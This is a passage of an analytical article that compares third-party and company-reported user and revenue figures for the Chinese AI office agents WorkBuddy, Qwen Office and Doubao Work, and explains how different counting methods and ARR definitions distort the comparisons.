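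The June figures below are from Analysys, reported by 定焦One, and the August figures are from Xsignal, published by 新京报. QuestMobile released its September ranking on October 20, and *3大巨头、19款应用，争抢AI时代的第一张船票* (李, 2026) describes it in detail. *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (界面新闻, 2026) gives QuestMobile's exact numbers for October. The November figures come from the companies themselves.

| Month | Source | Unit | WorkBuddy | Qwen Office | Doubao Work | Whole category |
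|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Analysys | Visits | 20.97 million | 7.88 million (QoderWork) | Not yet released | 60.62 million |
| August | Xsignal | Monthly users | 11.37 million | 1.22 million | Not listed | 21.15 million |
| September | QuestMobile | Monthly users | 32.35 million | 7.91 million | Fifth place | 142 million |
| October | QuestMobile | Monthly users | 36.67 million | 46.71 million | 19.26 million | 193 million |
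| November | Tencent and ByteDance | Daily users | Over 10 million | – | Over 8 million | – |

### Why visits are not users

Analysys counted visits to 17 office agents for desktop computers, and WorkBuddy received about a third of those visits. 定焦One explained that the figure counts visits to web pages from a PC, not daily users or paying companies. Zhu (2026), in *China's desktop AI*, calls them "PC-client visits", which sounds more like people opening an installed program.

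The difference between website visits and users matters because people install WorkBuddy. Someone who downloads it on June 1 and uses it every working day might visit the website only once, while someone who reads the website on three evenings and decides against the product could add three visits.

Coze's visit and user figures are hard to reconcile. Analysys counted about 14.41 million visits to ByteDance's products in June, of which 12.79 million went to Trae, leaving about 1.6 million for Coze. Xsignal's data imply that Coze had 4.9 million monthly users in July. Each user makes at least one visit, so unless Coze's traffic tripled in a month, Xsignal must count people whom Analysys leaves out, perhaps those on phones.

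QuestMobile counted 32.35 million WorkBuddy users in September, 647.1% more than a quarter earlier, which implies about 4.3 million in June. The 20.97 million visits in June would then be roughly five per user.

### How QuestMobile adds up devices

According to 数智前线, QuestMobile found that more than 110 million people used AI office products on phones in October and 82.3 million used them on PCs. These figures add up to almost exactly the published total of 193 million, so someone who sends the agent a task by phone and opens the result on a laptop probably counts as two users.

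QuestMobile's wording supports this. It referred to deduplicated users when it compared the audiences of DingTalk, WeCom and Feishu, but described the office agents' totals only as combined across devices. If it added the device figures together, the number of different people was between 111 million and 193 million.

The same thing may have happened with chatbots. 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57亿 同比增长44%* (2026) reports 1.157 billion users of general AI assistants in September, which would be over 80% of China's population.

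QuestMobile's category also covers much more than the leading agents. The top three together had 102.6 million users in October, so other products accounted for about 90 million. In July, before Qwen Office and Doubao Work came out, QuestMobile already counted about 105 million users of AI office products, while Xsignal's data imply only 13 million. Xsignal's office category is probably narrower, since its counts aren't generally lower. It gave the Doubao chatbot 553 million users in August, compared with QuestMobile's 419 million in September.

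### The 38-fold gap for Qwen Office

The gap between the two Qwen Office figures comes from two jumps of similar size. QuestMobile's September figure is 6.5 times Xsignal's August figure, and QuestMobile's figure then rose 5.9-fold in a month.

The jump from August to September is fairly plausible. Qwen Office was new in August, and its users almost quadrupled that month by Xsignal's count. QuestMobile also seems to count more users per office agent than Xsignal does, since WorkBuddy's figure rose 2.8 times from August to September.

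The October jump is much stranger because the same firm produced both figures. WorkBuddy grew 13% that month, while Qwen Office gained 38.8 million users, about three quarters of the category's increase.

Counting devices separately can't explain the difference. Even if every Qwen Office user were counted three times, once each for phone, computer and web, 7.9 million would become only 24 million. September's figures also seem to have covered several devices already, since 李 described WorkBuddy's figure that way. QuestMobile still listed QoderWork separately in September, but it ranked seventh, so adding its users to Qwen Office's would have less than doubled the total.

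DingTalk is the most likely explanation for the increase. 数智前线 reported that QuestMobile counts people who interacted with Qwen Office inside DingTalk during the month, but not people who only have access to it. If the September ranking left out DingTalk and the October one included it, tens of millions of users could have appeared at once. Alternatively, Alibaba may have started showing the agent to many more DingTalk users in October, in which case the growth was real. It isn't clear from the press reports on the two rankings which of these happened.

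They also don't explain what counts as an interaction. An employee who taps a button once to summarise a group chat may count the same as one who has the agent write long reports every day. So the October ranking is decent evidence that Qwen Office reaches the most people, but not that people use it the most.

Alibaba's own totals are higher still. A month after its launch, Qwen Office had more than 30 million users, according to 数智前线, and by December it had more than 55 million enterprise users. The 30 million total is almost four times QuestMobile's figure for September. It probably includes everyone who had ever tried the product, or everyone whose employer had turned it on.

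The same uncertainty affects Doubao Work's figures. It ranked below Qwen Office in September, so it had fewer than 7.91 million users that month. Its October figure is at least 2.4 times as high. Some of that increase could come from people who opened it inside Feishu's phone app, if QuestMobile began counting them in October.

### What the daily figures add

Daily users are a better measure of an office tool, because people who tried it once and left soon drop out of the count. 杨 (2026) reported in *腾讯 WorkBuddy 日活跃用户数超 1000 万* that WorkBuddy passed 10 million daily users in early November. Tencent also said that half of China's 500 largest companies use its enterprise edition, though a company could be counted even if only one small team used it.

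Neither company defined an active user or said whether its figure was an average or the best single day. An office agent with 8 million users each weekday and 3 million each weekend day would have a best day of 8 million but average 6.6 million over the week.

Dividing the daily figures by QuestMobile's October totals suggests that about 42% of Doubao Work's monthly users open it on a given day, compared with 27% for WorkBuddy. This comparison mixes sources and months, so it may overstate Doubao Work's lead. Doubao Work was growing quickly, and if its monthly users had increased by half by mid-November, its share would be 28%, about the same as WorkBuddy's.

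Tencent also disclosed that WorkBuddy uses more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 10 million per daily user. That average is about ten times what the hypothetical 20-step job in the section on prices would need. A small group of heavy users probably accounts for much of the total, but people who only open the program out of curiosity could not use that many tokens.

### Do people come back?

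Xsignal's August data are the most detailed on this, but they are from too early to cover Doubao Work properly.

| Product | Minutes per user in August | Uses per user in August |
|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| Qwen Office | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| Baidu Dazi | 2.5 | 4.7 |

WorkBuddy's users averaged almost one use per working day. Baidu Dazi had 7.88 million users, over six times as many as Qwen Office, but they spent only about half a minute on it each time. Many were probably just trying it out.

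As with Coze, though, minutes of use can understate how much people rely on an agent that works by itself, while an agent that needs constant correction will record more minutes. The number of uses is more informative, but it is biased against new products, because someone who joined on August 28 had only four days to use the agent that month.

QuestMobile's figures for AI office products as a whole suggest that people are using them more often. In October, people used them about 1.76 billion times on PCs and 1.08 billion times on phones, or roughly 21 times per PC user and 10 per phone user. Growth rates reported by 数智前线 imply that the January averages were about 10 on PCs and 6 on phones. New users who are only trying the products would normally lower these averages, so existing users must have become more active or the new ones must be using the products fairly often.

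Analysys also surveyed 1,200 users of office agents, and 55% had used WorkBuddy in the previous three months. Among people whose main agent was WorkBuddy, 92% were frequent users, against 88% for Qwen Office, Yicai reported. These percentages are less impressive than they look, since people tend to call an agent their main one because they use it often, and the survey left out those who had given up on office agents altogether.

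A retention rate would show directly whether people keep using a product. For Doubao Work, it could be the share of people who first used it in the last week of August and still used it in the last week of November. Neither ByteDance nor Tencent included a retention rate in its November 18 announcement.

### Free trials, promotion and switching

The free 30-day trials that began on Doubao Work's launch day ended on September 24. QuestMobile's October figure was much higher than September's, so usage did not collapse when these first trials ended. But the free offers continued into November, so a person could have used Doubao Work every day until the announcement without paying.

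A free offer also helped WorkBuddy grow. 东方财富网's *腾讯WorkBuddy 6月单月访问量超2000万* (2026) reported that Tencent had extended free use of its Hy3 model until August 5. Xsignal then measured growth of 72.9% for August. Most of August fell after the offer was due to end, so unless Tencent extended it again, the free model can't have been the only attraction. In July, the agent developer Jiang Qingyun told 定焦One that many users of WorkBuddy and similar Chinese agents stayed within the free allowance or bought small amounts of credits.

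New products and new places to open them probably mattered more than any single offer. The category QuestMobile tracks stayed between 102 and 107 million users from January to July, then almost doubled in three months after Qwen Office and Doubao Work came out. Baidu Dazi's figure rose 1,567.5% in the third quarter, but 李 noted that its phone app appeared only in August and started from a low base.

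Some of the growth also came from users switching between products from the same company. Alibaba replaced QoderWork with Qwen Office, and Tencent announced in September that it would shut down QClaw. A QClaw user who moves to WorkBuddy adds to WorkBuddy's user count without increasing the total number of users in the market.

In September, Doubao Work had less than 2% as many users as the Doubao chatbot, which had 419 million. The chatbot's audience had helped Doubao Work less than ByteDance might have hoped. The percentage was higher by October, but taking on the Doubao name in the merger had not made Doubao Work the leader.

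### Two revenue figures in one currency

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18 that WorkBuddy's annualised revenue was more than $500 million, based on the last seven days. 钛媒体's *腾讯：WorkBuddy近七天年化收入超5亿美元，三季度收入是第二季度的5倍以上* adds that this was over twice the revenue of Tencent Meeting, the company's video-call service. Working backwards, Yicai divided the total by 52:

$500 million ÷ 52 = $9.6 million a week, or about 64.5 million yuan

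That conversion uses a rate of about 6.71 yuan to the dollar. At the same rate, the two companies' figures compare as follows.

| | Doubao Work | WorkBuddy |
|---|---|---|
| In yuan | Over 2 billion | Over 3.36 billion |
| In dollars | Over $298 million | Over $500 million |
| Customers included | Companies | Apparently all |
| Period measured | Not stated | Seven days |

WorkBuddy's figure is about 1.7 times ByteDance's, but the two figures don't show which product earns more. ByteDance left out everyone who pays for a personal plan, while Tencent appears to have included individuals who buy credits. Both companies also gave only a minimum.

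ARR normally means the yearly value of the subscriptions customers hold at a given moment. If a company buys 100 Doubao Work seats at 198 yuan a month, ARR rises by 237,600 yuan immediately, although the company has paid only 19,800 yuan for the first month. A product less than three months old can therefore have an ARR of 2 billion yuan while having received far less.

Annualising a week is riskier. Yicai wrote that a month is normally the shortest reasonable period and that a quarter is more stable. If a customer paid 1.2 million yuan for a year's service and Tencent counted the whole payment in the week it arrived, multiplying that week by 52 would add 62.4 million yuan to the annual figure. Tencent may well spread such payments over the year, but the reports of Lau's remarks don't mention whether it does. The seven days also probably included November 11, China's biggest shopping festival,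 so any sale that Tencent held that day would have raised the total.

However, an average over a longer period would understate WorkBuddy's current revenue, because it would include many weeks when the product earned much less. Revenue in the third quarter was more than five times that of the second.

Both figures are less predictable because of how customers pay. Yicai cited research by the firm iiMedia, which found that about half of companies paying for office agents had a basic subscription plus charges for extra use. The subscription will probably continue next month, but the extra charges depend on how much work employees give the agent. Lau compared the opportunity to online games, where players who buy items can spend far more than a fixed price. Such spending would be good for Tencent's revenue, but it is hard to project from one week's figures.

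### Does the 2 billion yuan include Feishu contracts?

ByteDance hasn't said. The poster on which it published the figure, reproduced by 凤凰网科技, does not define ARR or list the products it covers.

If a company already pays 300,000 yuan a year for Feishu and adds Doubao Work for another 50,000, it could contribute 50,000 yuan to Doubao Work's ARR, or 350,000 if ByteDance counts the whole contract. In the second case, most of the revenue would come from a Feishu subscription that predates Doubao Work.

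The figure could include some of Feishu's subscriptions but not all of them, because they were already worth more than 3 billion yuan a year before the launch. Yicai wrote that Doubao Work could not have reached 2 billion yuan in three months without Feishu's customers, but that is a claim about who bought the product and doesn't establish which contracts ByteDance counted.

Earlier sales of AI products to Feishu customers are a more likely source of overlap. Most of Feishu's new customers were already buying its AI products in the second quarter, before Doubao Work became the brand for ByteDance's workplace AI. 财新网's *飞书上半年ARR增速创新高 字节跳动加大投资企业市场* (2026) called Feishu's ARR growth in the first half of the year a record. 钛媒体 reported that the growth rate was 2.5 times that of a year earlier, so ARR itself did not necessarily grow 2.5 times. Feishu was selling a lot of AI before August 25, and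 ByteDance may have moved some of those contracts under the Doubao Work name.

The number is also plausible without any of them. At the team plan's prices, 2 billion yuan a year equals between 840,000 and 1 million paid seats, or roughly one for every eight to ten daily users. That would be fast growth, but not impossible for a product sold to Feishu's existing customers.

ByteDance's figure may include more than subscriptions. In July, DoNews reported an ARR of $4 billion for ByteDance's model business, calculated from average consumption that month. If ByteDance used the same method for Doubao Work, the product would need about 167 million yuan of business in one month to reach 2 billion yuan. Some revenue could also appear in both totals, because companies use Doubao Work's AI points to pay for model use.

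Until ByteDance explains what it counted, adding the 2 billion yuan to Feishu's ARR risks counting the same contracts twice. The most useful extra number would be the result of the same calculation for August 24, the day before the launch.

### What the growth costs

Revenue also leaves out the cost of serving these users. Tencent's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was 68.1 billion yuan and would have been 83.3 billion without its new AI products, according to a DoNews column. The difference was 15.2 billion yuan, up from 8.8 billion in the first quarter.

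At the annualised rate Lau gave, WorkBuddy would bring in about 840 million yuan a quarter, roughly an eighteenth of that 15.2 billion yuan difference. The difference also includes Tencent's models, its chatbot Yuanbao and an assistant for WeChat, so it isn't a fair measure of WorkBuddy alone. But the comparison shows how far revenue would have to grow to pay for Tencent's AI products as a group. ByteDance isn't publicly listed and did not publish Doubao Work's costs with its revenue figure, so buyers and competitors can't make this rough comparison for Doubao Work.
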